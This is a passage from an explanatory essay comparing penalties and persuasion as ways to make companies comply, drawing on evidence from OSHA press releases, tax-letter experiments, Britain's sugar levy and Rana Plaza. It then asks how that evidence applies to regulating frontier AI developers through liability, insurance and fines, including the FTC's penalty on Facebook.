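Government sponsorship alone may achieve less. In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary 33/50 scheme invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% and then by 50%. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) describes a dispute over whether it worked. Research published in 1999 found that the scheme led to significant reductions, but Vidovic and Khanna later argued that the effect disappears after adjusting for changes over time that affected all companies, so the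 scheme may have looked effective because pollution was already falling.

### What happened when a regulator named offenders

Companies write their own pledges but have less control over what others publish about them. Lenox told the Duke student newspaper that public pressure and more efficient production were the main reasons the chemical industry as a whole had become cleaner. That was his judgement, which his study did not measure. Research on workplace safety provides a much better test of the effect of publicity.

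In 2009 OSHA began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever it fined an employer more than about $40,000 ($45,000 in some regions). Two of its regions had followed a similar rule since 2002. Matthew Johnson, an economist at Duke University, used the cutoff to measure the effect of publicity. An employer fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the larger fine. Publicity was therefore close to random among employers fined near the cutoff.

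Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, then looked at other nearby workplaces in the same industry. If their safety improved more after a fine just above the cutoff than after one just below it, the publicity was the likely cause. The comparison could mislead if officials pushed fines above the cutoff in places where employers were about to improve anyway, but it is hard to see how officials would know that. OSHA had not publicly announced the new policy, so employers also had little chance to bargain their fines down to avoid a press release.

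After a press release about one workplace's violations, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, according to the American Economic Association's research summary *Regulation by shaming* (2020). The summary compares this with the 48% fall that typically follows an inspection of the workplace itself. The effect weakened with distance but was still detectable up to 50 kilometres away.

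Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does, because a release reaches many employers at once. In a 2022 presentation of the research, he estimated that employers within 50 kilometres improved 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them. With about 280 such employers, that equals 210 inspections. The releases he studied announced unusually large penalties, so OSHA could not expect the same result from every additional release. Newspapers would also probably stop printing them if they received one every day.

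Recorded violations are an imperfect measure of safety, but the press releases also led to fewer injuries. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that fewer workers were killed as well. This is much stronger evidence of general deterrence than earlier research on workplace safety found, perhaps because more employers heard about other companies' fines through the press releases.

### Was it the shame or the fine?

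Employers may have improved because the news reminded them that OSHA could fine them too, or because they feared how workers and customers would react if their own violations appeared in the newspaper. Johnson favours the second explanation, mainly because employers improved more where unions were strong. According to the American Economic Association's summary, they improved substantially in those areas and not at all where unions were weak. Johnson's own presentation more cautiously describes a "much larger effect" in areas with more union members. Either way, bad publicity seems to matter most when workers have enough bargaining power to use it.

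That doesn't completely rule out fear of fines. Unions can help workers contact OSHA, so employers with strong unions may also be more likely to be inspected. Johnson and colleagues also found that unions strengthened the effect of legal protection against unfair dismissal. The press releases had a larger effect where local newspapers were strong, but this fits both explanations, since employers have to hear the news before they can react to it.

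Some anecdotes suggest that reputation matters to companies. According to the Sanford School, a former head of OSHA said company lawyers had told him their clients worried more about appearing in a press release than about the fine. He had an interest in defending the press-release policy, and the lawyers had an interest in complaining about it. In another case, Starbucks stopped buying from a flavouring manufacturer a week after a press release described safety violations there, and losing a large customer can easily cost more than a $40,000 fine.

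Johnson's study is evidence that publicity changes employers' behaviour, but it is only partly evidence for persuasion. Employers on both sides of the cutoff had been inspected and fined similar amounts, so the fine alone can't explain the difference between them. But the publicity depended on the inspection and the fine. An official finding is also more believable than a campaign group's accusation, and it names a specific violation that the employer can't easily deny. The study doesn't show that newspaper criticism works as well when no authority has investigated.

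### Making companies publish their own records

A law can also make companies disclose information about their conduct without setting new standards for it. The Toxics Release Inventory is one example. Another is the Dodd-Frank Act, which in 2010, the year of the explosion at Massey Energy's coal mine, required listed companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already on the mine safety regulator's website, so the change offers an unusual chance to study the effect of showing new readers information that was already public.

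*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to include safety information in their financial reports with mines whose owners did not. Relative to the other mines, those covered by the requirement had 11% fewer citations for safety violations and 13% fewer injuries. Their output per worker also fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that they gave up some production for safety. The reports contained nothing that was previously secret, so investors seem to have reacted because the reports drew their attention to safety.

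The mines in both groups faced the same safety standards before and after the change, so a threat of new fines doesn't easily explain the result. But Massey was also a listed company, and other listed mine owners may have become more careful even without the new reports, because their shareholders had just seen how much a disaster could cost. The records they had to publish came from government inspectors, so here too the publicity depended on enforcement.

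### Do boycotts and campaigns work without the state?

Activist campaigns come closer to persuasion alone, because activists have no legal power over the company. In the 1990s, the campaign against sweatshops targeted brands such as Nike, Adidas and Reebok over wages and conditions at their suppliers' factories. In *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, Harrison and Scorse (2010) compared wage changes in Indonesia after the campaigns began, between foreign-owned and exporting factories in the regions and industries that activists targeted and other factories.

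Wages rose considerably faster at the targeted factories than at untargeted ones, without anyone fining the brands. This comparison matters because the Indonesian government was also raising the minimum wage in these years. Profits and investment fell at the targeted factories, and some of the smaller ones became more likely to close, but Harrison and Scorse found no significant effect on overall employment.

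It is less clear that a boycott could achieve the same for safety. Activists can check a pay rise by asking workers what they earn, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a chemical plant had become less likely to explode. A company under pressure could publish a new safety code instead of replacing old valves. The sportswear brands also depended on customers who could easily switch to another brand. Many chemical companies sell mainly to other businesses, and few shoppers would know which to boycott.

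Industry programmes can also weaken this kind of pressure. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that after the Bhopal disaster, an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies in the industry more than before. This harm decreased once the industry had set up its self-regulatory programme. The other companies would deserve that protection if they had become safer, and the accident research gives some reason to think they had. But King and Lenox point out that a trade association can also protect its members by changing how the public sees them, without addressing the underlying problem.

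## What happens when penalties and persuasion are compared directly?

Anti-sweatshop activists targeted sportswear brands while safety inspectors visited factories, so any difference in their results could come from the type of company rather than the method. Tax authorities can run fairer tests because they write to thousands of taxpayers at once. They can randomly assign people to receive a threat, an appeal to conscience or neither, then check their records to see who pays. Most of these letters only describe existing penalties, so the experiments compare moral appeals with reminders of punishment rather than punishment itself.

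### Letters to individual taxpayers

In 1994 Minnesota tried both approaches on income taxpayers. *Do Normative Appeals Affect Tax Compliance?* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 2001) compared two large groups, each sent a different moral appeal, with a group sent no letter. It found little evidence that the appeals changed reported income or tax payments overall, although some types of taxpayer seemed to respond.

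People on low and middle incomes reported slightly more income when told that an audit was likely. But high earners who were told this reported much less than those who were not. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, suggest this is because an audit is partly a negotiation, so a wealthy taxpayer who expects to bargain with an auditor may start with a low figure.

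An Austrian experiment measured the difference more precisely. Households there with a television or radio must register and pay a licence fee, which cost most of them €206 to €263 a year in 2005. For *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field*, Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler (2009) worked with the agency that collects the fee and studied about 50,000 people it suspected of not paying. Some received the agency's standard letter. Others received a version with an extra paragraph, which either appealed to fairness by saying that evaders harm honest households or mentioned that 94% of households had registered. Half of the versions also warned that an inspector would visit anyone who did not reply, with possible legal consequences and considerable costs. The table shows the share of recipients who registered within 50 days.

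| Extra paragraph | Without the threat | With the threat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.62% | 9.67% |
| 94% of households comply | 8.23% | 9.70% |
| Appeal to fairness | 8.19% | 9.32% |

The threat raised registrations by about one percentage point, or 15%, whichever letter it was added to. Neither the appeal to fairness nor the figure for other households made a statistically significant difference. *Testing enforcement strategies in the field* (2013), the published version of the study, reports the same pattern.

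Sending a letter had a much larger effect than its wording. Of the people the agency sent a letter, 7.7% registered (including those whose letters never arrived), compared with 0.8% of those sent nothing over the same period. Some may have registered because the letter made it easier. But a follow-up survey found that receiving a letter also made people think they were more likely to be caught, and every envelope contained a leaflet stating the maximum fine. Even the people who received the appeal to fairness were told about the penalty, so the experiment can't show what an appeal would achieve without a penalty.

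The sample also put moral appeals at a disadvantage. Most Austrians who felt morally obliged to pay had presumably already done so, so the agency was writing to people who were less likely to care. The result is useful for deciding how to treat suspected evaders, but it doesn't show that conscience plays little part in why the other 94% pay.

*Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2024) combined 53 studies of randomised tax experiments. On average, about 25% of taxpayers who received no message did what the authority wanted, such as filing a return or paying on time. This share is low because many experiments involved people who had already missed a deadline. A neutral reminder raised compliance by 2.7 percentage points, to about 28%. Adding a moral appeal or another message without a threat raised it by a further 1.4 points, to about 29%, while adding a threat to the reminder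 instead raised it by 3.2 points, to about 31%.

The experiments took place in different countries, which could distort these averages. A fairer analysis compares only letters within the same experiment, where threats beat other messages by 2.4 points. Antinyan and Asatryan found no moral message that worked as well as a threat, whether it mentioned public services, other taxpayers' honesty or a duty to pay.

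These numbers are probably too high. Antinyan and Asatryan found signs that researchers tended to report positive, statistically significant results. That could exaggerate the effects of both threats and appeals, so it casts more doubt on the size of the effects than on the finding that threats work better. However, Fellner and colleagues mention a small American experiment from 1967 in which moral appeals worked slightly better than threats, though a 1991 replication found no effect of either.

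### Do companies respond in the same way?

About 63% of the estimates in the meta-analysis concern only individuals, and 24% concern only businesses. Antinyan and Asatryan found no consistent difference between the two groups, but experiments on companies have produced conflicting results.

The most favourable result for moral appeals comes from Bulgaria, where employers often avoid payroll tax by under-reporting wages and paying the rest in cash. In *How to Improve Small Firms' Payroll Tax Compliance?*, Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz (2024) randomly assigned small and medium-sized firms to receive a neutral message, one of several appeals about what taxes pay for, or notice that they had a 1%, 10%, 40% or 60% chance of being audited. Unlike in most such experiments, the tax authority then carried out audits at the rates it had announced.

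Firms told they had a 60% chance of being audited paid about $353 more payroll tax a month than firms that received the neutral message. The most effective moral appeal raised payments by $165 a month. The effects of the appeals and the low audit probabilities grew over four months and then faded. The effects of the 40% and 60% probabilities lasted longer, perhaps partly because many of those firms really were audited.

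Moral appeals look better when the cost of audits is included. Across all versions, appeals returned an average of $351 per letter after costs, compared with $298 for audit notices. The average for audit notices includes those that gave a 1% chance of an audit, which few firms would fear. The best audit notice still raised about 50% more revenue per letter than the best appeal. An authority with few auditors might reasonably send appeals to most firms and keep credible threats for the ones it most suspects.

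In an Israeli experiment, neither a warning about punishment nor a moral appeal significantly increased the sales that corporations reported or the tax they paid. Ariel (2012), in *Deterrence and Moral Persuasion Effects on Corporate Tax Compliance*, sent 731 corporations a letter about punishment and new auditing methods, sent 732 a letter about the public services that taxes pay for, and compared both groups with 2,932 corporations that received nothing. The corporations that received the moral letter claimed more tax deductions, so the appeal may have cost the state money. CrimeSolutions notes that the experiment excluded companies listed on the stock exchange and the 500 with the highest revenues, which leaves open how large companies would respond.

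Unlike the Bulgarian notices, the Israeli letter was not part of a programme of audits at announced rates, and companies may not have believed it. But letters can work on companies when the threat is vivid enough. In *The 100 Million Nudge*, Holz, List and colleagues tested messages on more than 56,000 firms and 28,000 self-employed people in the Dominican Republic. Reminding them that tax evaders can go to prison or have their names published greatly increased compliance. Doerrenberg and colleagues also cite two experiments on firms that pay value added tax, in which moral appeals had very little effect.

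*Heard it through the Grapevine*, by Boning, Guyton and colleagues, reports an experiment on 12,172 American firms that seemed to be falling behind on the taxes they withhold from employees' wages. The Internal Revenue Service sent some firms a letter that mentioned possible penalties, sent an officer to others and left the rest alone. Visited firms paid an average of $3,686 more in the following quarter, about a third of what they had paid in the quarter before the experiment. A year after the visit, they were still paying $1,652 more per quarter. The letter did not raise average payments, although it made firms slightly more likely to pay something.

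Neither version appealed to conscience, so the experiment doesn't show whether penalties work better than persuasion. It shows that the person who delivers a message can matter more than its contents. The officers mainly explained what the firm owed and asked questions, and their visits still worked. Workplace inspections without a penalty, by contrast, seem to do little to reduce injuries. One likely reason is that the IRS could soon see whether a firm had paid, while a safety inspector may not return for years.

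The visits also affected firms that no officer had visited. On average, a firm in the experiment shared its tax preparer with 23 other firms, and a year after the visit each of these was paying about $243 more per quarter. Over four quarters, these connected firms paid 1.2 times as much extra tax in total as the visited firms did. Letters had no measurable effect on connected firms. As with the fines on American paper mills, much of the visits' effect came from other firms that heard about them.

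### A sugar target and a sugar tax in Britain

Paying tax is unusually easy to observe, and a company can do it without changing its products. Britain has used both a voluntary target and a tax to get companies to change their recipes. From 2016 the government asked food companies to remove 20% of the sugar from products such as biscuits, cakes, chocolate, breakfast cereals and yogurts by 2020, with no penalty for failing. That year it also announced the Soft Drinks Industry Levy, which took effect in April 2018. Companies initially paid 18 pence per litre on drinks with 5 to 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, and 24 pence on drinks with more.

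According to official figures for products sold in shops, the average sugar content of foods in the voluntary programme fell by 3.5% between 2015 and 2020, while that of drinks covered by the levy fell by 46%. Both averages are weighted by sales, so they reflect changes in what people bought as well as in recipes, and neither measures children's health.

The levy is a tax, not a fine, so a company can legally keep selling sugary drinks if it pays. But the levy gave manufacturers a strong reason to cut sugar. At the original rates, the maker of a drink with 9 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres owed 24 pence a litre, while the maker of the same drink with 4.9 grams owed no tax. Because the government gave two years' notice, many companies changed their recipes before they owed anything.

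The difference between 3.5% and 46% exaggerates the advantage of the tax, because sugar is much easier to remove from drinks than from cakes. A manufacturer can replace the sugar in lemonade with water and a little sweetener, but in a cake, sugar also provides bulk and texture. Even within the voluntary programme, sugar fell by more than 10% in yogurts and breakfast cereals but hardly changed in chocolate.

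Milk-based drinks are a closer comparison, because the government exempted them from the levy and set a voluntary target instead. Their average sugar content fell by roughly 30% from its 2017 level, well beyond the 20% the government had asked for. The voluntary approach looks far more successful for these drinks, but their makers knew that a tax might follow if they did nothing, because ministers had said they would review the exemption in 2020 and take the industry's progress into account. The result is therefore better evidence for voluntary action under a regulatory threat than for persuasion alone. In 2025 the government decided to end the exemption from 2028 anyway, which gives companies less reason to trust a similar offer in future.

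### Bangladesh after Rana Plaza

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Western clothing brands had long asked their suppliers to follow codes of conduct and paid auditors to check. Auditors had visited two of the building's factories under one such code, but the audits did not cover structural safety.

After the collapse, more than 200 brands, mostly European, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with two international union federations. Engineers inspected about 1,600 factories, published what they found and set deadlines for repairs. A factory that refused to make repairs could lose the business of every brand in the scheme. The Accord was legally binding on the brands, and the unions could take a brand to arbitration if it did not meet its obligations. They did so twice, and one case settled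 for $2.3 million.

A group of mainly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, set up their own scheme instead, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It also inspected factories and cut off suppliers that would not make repairs. But no union signed it, and workers' representatives had no comparable way to enforce the brands' promises.

By the end of 2018, the Accord and the Alliance both reported that their factories had completed about 90% of the required repairs. This is some evidence that the Accord's stronger contract wasn't essential. The comparison is imperfect because the schemes covered different factories, relied on their own engineers' reports and could drop their worst-performing suppliers. The Alliance's members would also have looked bad if they had fallen far behind the stricter Accord.

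Both schemes penalised factories in the same way, through the loss of orders. So the larger contrast is with the old codes, under which dangerous buildings had stayed in use for years. Even in that comparison, we can't credit the penalty with all of the improvement, because the new schemes also replaced auditors with checklists with structural engineers, and the whole industry was under intense public scrutiny.

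A randomised study isolates the effect of enforcement better. Bangladeshi law requires factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many had neglected the rule. Laura Boudreau, an economist at Columbia University, worked with the Alliance to enforce the rule at a randomly chosen subset of 84 garment factories. These factories complied more with the law, their committees became more effective, and measures of safety improved slightly. Boudreau found no sign that workers or the factories' efficiency suffered. Most of the improvement came from factories that were already better managed.

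The study suggests that enforcing an existing rule can change what happens in practice, although the effect on physical safety was small. Because no group of factories received only advice or encouragement, the study can't show that enforcement works better than persuasion. The enforcers were also private buyers rather than the state.

### Do penalties destroy goodwill?

Some economists and psychologists worry that a penalty can make behaviour worse by replacing a sense of duty with a calculation of costs, an effect they call crowding out. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for parents who collected a child more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.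 At the centres with a fine, the number of late parents rose, settled at about twice the original level, and stayed there after the centres abolished the fine.

Becker's formula predicts the opposite, since even a small fine makes lateness more expensive. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have stopped seeing lateness as an imposition on the teacher and started seeing it as a service they could buy. Or they may have feared something worse, such as the centre refusing to keep their child, until they learned from the small fine that this was the worst they would face. The second explanation depends on what parents learned and doesn't require any loss of goodwill. It should still seriously concern regulators, because a company may also learn from a trivial fine that nothing worse will follow.

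The experiment involved only ten centres, a tiny fine, and parents dealing with people they saw every day, so it doesn't show that a large fine on a company would have the same effect. The Austrian experiment tested, almost by accident, whether threats destroy goodwill among far more people. Many of the letters went to people who were already paying the licence fee but whose details did not match the agency's records. The law required them to reply, but the agency never punished those who didn't. If threats destroyed goodwill, these honest people should have been less willing to help.

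The threat did not make recipients less likely to reply to correct their details. Without an extra paragraph, 29.1% replied, and with the threat 29.7% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The appeal to fairness reduced the share to 25.9%, and telling people that 94% of households complied reduced it to 27.5%. Fellner and colleagues suggest that both messages reminded honest people that others were cheating them. These results point in the opposite direction from the day-care study, but they are only a mild test of goodwill because returning a prepaid form is a small favour.

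Short and Toffel found that factories kept their promises more often when nobody had explicitly threatened them, which gives the crowding-out theory some support. But close monitoring also helped, which is hard to explain if any sign of distrust destroys cooperation. It seems to matter whether a cooperative company feels threatened itself or sees the regulator dealing with another company. The firms that Thornton and colleagues surveyed were reassured when they saw the regulator dealing with others.

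### Do combined approaches beat either alone?

Combining a threat and a moral appeal in one letter doesn't seem to help. In Austria, 9.67% of people registered after the threat alone and 9.32% after the threat with an appeal to fairness, a difference that was not statistically significant. The meta-analysis can't show whether combining them helps, because Antinyan and Asatryan counted any letter that contained a threat as a threat, even if it also appealed to conscience. *Investigating Tax Compliance with Mixed-Methods Approach* describes an experiment on more than 3,000 Latvian businesses that paid unusually low wages for their industry and region. Some received an appeal to raise wages, and others received the same appeal with a paragraph about audits. Every version had a positive effect, so the appeal worked even without the paragraph about audits.

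Advocates of responsive regulation want regulators to persuade first and then punish those who do not respond. None of these experiments tested that sequence. The closest case is British milk drinks, whose makers had a target, a review date and a tax that already applied to similar products. They cut sugar much more than the food companies did, but an unknown part of the difference arose because drinks are easier to change.

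Adding a credible threat to a request usually raised compliance, while adding a moral appeal to a threat did not. The evidence that combining the two approaches works better than persuasion alone is therefore stronger than the evidence that it works better than penalties alone. The case for keeping persuasion rests more on cost, since a letter costs much less than an audit. To find out whether the sequence itself works, a regulator would have to randomly assign some companies to advice followed by escalating penalties, and others to a fine for the first violation.

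## Does evidence from other industries apply to AI companies?

A tax authority learns within weeks whether a letter persuaded anyone to pay, but nobody can find out that quickly whether a safety rule makes an AI disaster less likely. Frontier AI developers differ from factories and paper mills in other ways too. Some of these differences weaken the case for penalties, while others make penalties easier to apply or weaken persuasion even more.

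### Disasters too rare to count

Levine and colleagues could measure the effect of inspections in California because workplace injuries are common. The worst harms people fear from AI, such as a model helping someone release a dangerous pathogen, are rare or have never happened. Suppose six developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and a new rule halves that chance. The rule would raise the chance of ten years without a disaster from 55% to 74%. A decade without disasters is likely either way, so it would be very weak evidence that the rule worked.

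Ten years without a disaster after a voluntary pledge is weak evidence that the pledge worked. Researchers can count smaller accidents instead, but these are a good guide only if the precautions that prevent them also prevent disasters. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, may have prevented accidents without reducing pollution, so progress on one danger doesn't guarantee progress on another.

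The rarity of disasters is a bigger problem for liability than for inspections. A developer that skips a safety test will probably go years without being sued, because most untested models won't cause a disaster. A regulator can fine the developer for skipping the test, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

### Damage that no company could pay for

Becker's condition for deterrence assumes that the company can pay the penalty. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when it can't. People or companies are judgment proof if they own less than a court orders them to pay. In Shavell's simplest example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because they lose everything in both cases.

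He also imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that runs a nuclear plant, where a serious accident could do $1 billion of harm. Suppose the chance of an accident is 1% a year, and better training would halve it for $4 million a year. The training would prevent an average of $5 million of harm a year, which is more than it costs. But the company can lose only $200 million, so the training would save it just $1 million a year, and the company is better off without it. Raising the penalty from $1 billion to $10 billion wouldn't change this, because the company would still have only $200 million to lose.

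A company that doesn't have to pay for all the harm it causes may build a plant that it would never have built otherwise. In Shavell's model, companies with very few assets take no care, and above that level, companies with more assets take more care.

The type of liability matters too. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Suppose the electricity company is worth $500 million. Under strict liability, the training saves it $2.5 million a year, which is still less than the training costs. But if courts accept the training as reasonable care, the company can escape liability under a negligence rule by providing it. That saves $5 million a year, so the company pays for the training. However, strict liability can produce more care than negligence when precautions cost money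 rather than effort (MacMinn, 2002, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*).

The largest AI developers are better able than most companies to pay damages for ordinary harms. Fox Business' *Facebook investors shrug off $5B fine, as critics blast FTC* put Facebook's value in 2019 at more than $584 billion, enough to pay almost any judgment. But an engineered pandemic could do trillions of dollars of damage, more than a company of that value could pay, and much smaller judgments would bankrupt smaller developers.

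Shavell considered several remedies. A law could require companies to buy insurance, which would make them pay for the risk through their premiums. This works if the insurer can see how careful the company is and charge accordingly. If it can't, insurance may make matters worse, because a fully insured company no longer risks even its own assets. A law could instead require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that this may exclude companies that ought to be allowed to operate, such as one that could pay for the average harm from its activity but not for the worst case. Safety regulation avoids the problem of limited assets by requiring precautions in advance, but the regulator has to know which precautions to require. Criminal penalties can deter managers who have little money at stake. Shavell thought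 a combination would probably work best because each remedy was imperfect.

### Making developers pay for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims. He therefore proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that the developer can pay for, courts should also award punitive damages for the disasters that haven't happened.

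Suppose releasing a model carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. The average harm is $1 billion, but the developer will ignore most of it because it could never pay for the full damage. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a smaller accident of the same kind. If a court adds $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, the developer will pay an average of $1 billion, which gives it a financial reason to take the larger risk seriously.

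American law doesn't currently allow this. Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that plaintiffs usually have to prove negligence, and that courts have limited power to award punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* that punitive damages will rarely be constitutional if they are ten or more times the compensation. If the smaller accident did $50 million of damage, Weil's approach would require punitive damages of 200 times the compensation. He also wants strict liability, and in *Your AI Breaks It?* he compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite, where the law already makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful.

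The proposal could also encourage the wrong precautions. A developer might prevent the small accidents that trigger lawsuits without reducing the risk of a catastrophe, and everyone else would lose the warning those accidents might have given. Weil acknowledges this danger in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, but replies that damages should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are linked, so that developers pay most for accidents whose prevention would also prevent a catastrophe. This is sensible in principle, but a court would have to estimate the link, as well as the probability and cost of an event that has never happened. Experts' estimates of these numbers differ by large factors, so damages would vary widely depending on which estimates the court used.

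Another problem is that the first serious accident might be the catastrophe itself. Damages of $10 billion would also bankrupt many developers, which brings back the problem the damages were supposed to solve. This is one reason to combine damages with compulsory insurance. Harvard College (2026) describes a version of Weil's framework in which insurance requirements rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. But insurers would need to judge how safe a model is, and they have little experience with that.

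Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that liability should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks liability should play the main role, because it makes developers pay for the risks they impose on others. His strongest point is that a regulator has to know which precautions work, while liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, who knows more. But no court has awarded damages on Weil's theory, so there is no evidence of how developers would respond. The best evidence on personal liability links the *Gantler* ruling to fewer injuries, but those were harms that companies could afford to pay for.

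### Unsettled standards and competition

Safety inspectors know what an unguarded machine looks like and how to fix it. There is no similar agreement on how much testing makes a powerful AI model safe to release, or on what a developer should do when the results are ambiguous. This makes it harder for regulators to fine developers for unsafe practices and for courts to decide whether they were negligent. A regulator could instead require developers to write safety plans and follow them. That is easier to enforce, but developers may comply only on paper. When certifiers checked the chemical industry's management systems, there was no detectable fall in emissions.

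Vague standards weaken pledges as well. If a company promises to test its models "responsibly", few actions would clearly break that promise, so campaigners can't easily show that the company has broken it.

Developers know much more than regulators about their own models because they run most of the tests and hold the results. This makes regulators less likely to notice a breach and information from employees more valuable. But there are very few frontier developers, so a regulator with enough skilled staff could monitor all of them continuously and would be far more likely to detect a breach than any workplace regulator is. Every developer would also hear about a penalty against a rival.

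Competition increases the gain from cutting corners. Suppose a developer would earn $10 million more by skipping a round of tests, and another $90 million by reaching the market first as a result. With the same 5% chance of being caught, the loss needed to deter the developer rises from $200 million to $2 billion.

Competition weakens voluntary restraint even more. However sincere its managers are, a developer that voluntarily delays a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A law that makes all developers run the same tests removes much of this disadvantage, but only against competitors in the countries where it applies.

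### Facebook's $5 billion penalty

Another doubt about fines is that technology companies may be too rich to care. The best-known test began in 2012, when Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, that it had deceived users about privacy. Facebook agreed to run a privacy programme and have an outside firm assess it every two years. According to the *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019), Facebook still let outside apps collect data about users' friends, and one app developer harvested data for Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook's internal documents showed that it let apps collect excessive data if they spent enough on its advertising, and cut off those that didn't. The accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers were assessing the privacy programme during this time.

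In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion. Polonetsky (2019), in *Statement by FPF CEO Jules Polonetsky*, noted that this was more than 15 times the agency's previous record for a privacy violation. It was also more than twice what a European regulator could have imposed, but it equalled only about four weeks of Facebook's revenue, which was $16.9 billion that quarter according to Kelleher (2019), in *Facebook Earnings*.

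Facebook's share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn, so it can't show whether the fine changed how its engineers handle data. Critics nevertheless cited it as proof that the fine had failed. TechSpot's *Facebook's $5 billion fine adds $10 billion to company's value* reported that the shares rose 1.81% on news of the penalty. Euronews (2019) shows that by April investors already expected a multibillion-dollar fine, so the rise in July may reflect relief that the uncertainty was over.

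There is better evidence that the company changed its practice. Its finance chief told investors that the privacy work would make product development "more difficult, time-consuming, and costly", according to Fortune (2019). Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, says it has spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019 (Meta, 2025). Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* says more than 3,000 people work mainly on privacy, and the privacy chief, quoted there, dates the change to the summer of 2019. These are the company's own figures, and Europe's new data protection law was also putting pressure on it. But the timing fits the settlement well, and it is hard to believe that Facebook would have spent so much without being forced to.

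The reported spending is larger than the fine. Facebook paid the $5 billion once, but the settlement's requirements apply for 20 years, so they may well have affected its behaviour more than the fine did. Chopra voted against the settlement because he thought even these requirements were too weak. In his view, they let Facebook decide how much data to collect "as long as it creates a paper trail", and left its advertising business unchanged. He also objected that the settlement gave Facebook's officers and directors immunity, although they had been legally required to make the company comply with the 2012 order.

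The FTC's majority replied in Simons, Phillips and Wilson's *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons* (2019) that the settlement far exceeded what the agency could expect to win in court years later. Both sides may be right, because a company rich enough to afford the fine can also afford to fight for a smaller one. Fox Business cites a report that the agency first considered penalties in the tens of billions of dollars, but settled for less after Facebook resisted and officials worried about a long lawsuit.

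In 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied with its 2020 privacy order. The FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order* says the independent assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy programme, and that this was the third time the agency had needed to act. The FTC proposed to ban Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Round Three FTC Proposes Further Restrictions on Meta's Privacy Practices* (2023). Meta replied in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) that its programme was working well.

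Some of the allegations are weak evidence of whether the penalty worked. Fortune's *Breaking down the FTC's bombshell Meta accusations* (2023) describes an allegation that apps kept receiving data after their access should have expired, which Meta blamed on a coding oversight. The sharing ended in mid-2020, soon after the order took effect that April. The assessor's criticisms are more serious because they concern the programme that the order created.

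Meta went to court to stop the FTC from changing the order. A judge refused, but an appeals court revived the challenge in May 2025. The FTC's *Litigation Status Report June 2026* (2026) lists two unresolved lawsuits over the matter. The FTC has spent more than three years arguing about whether it may tighten the order. A penalty that may arrive years later, or not at all, is a much weaker deterrent than its size suggests.

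### Privacy and hate speech laws in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the law's effect on more than 27,000 popular websites. They counted the outside companies, such as advertising and analytics firms, whose technology each website used. A week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these companies for visitors from the EU.

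By the end of 2018 the overall reduction had disappeared. Websites may have cut back because they feared a wave of fines, and relaxed when it didn't come. But the reduction lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. This again suggests that a high maximum fine does little without continued enforcement. The researchers also found that websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, which increased the market share of Google and Facebook.

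Some companies complied only superficially. The law requires companies that rely on consent to make it freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), by Midas Nouwens and colleagues, examined consent pop-ups from the five leading suppliers on 680 popular British websites. Only 11.8% met the minimum requirements the researchers derived from European law. In an experiment, removing the "reject" button from the first page raised the share of people who consented by more than 20 percentage points. A company could therefore ask for consent, as the law requires, while designing the pop-up to make people more likely to agree.

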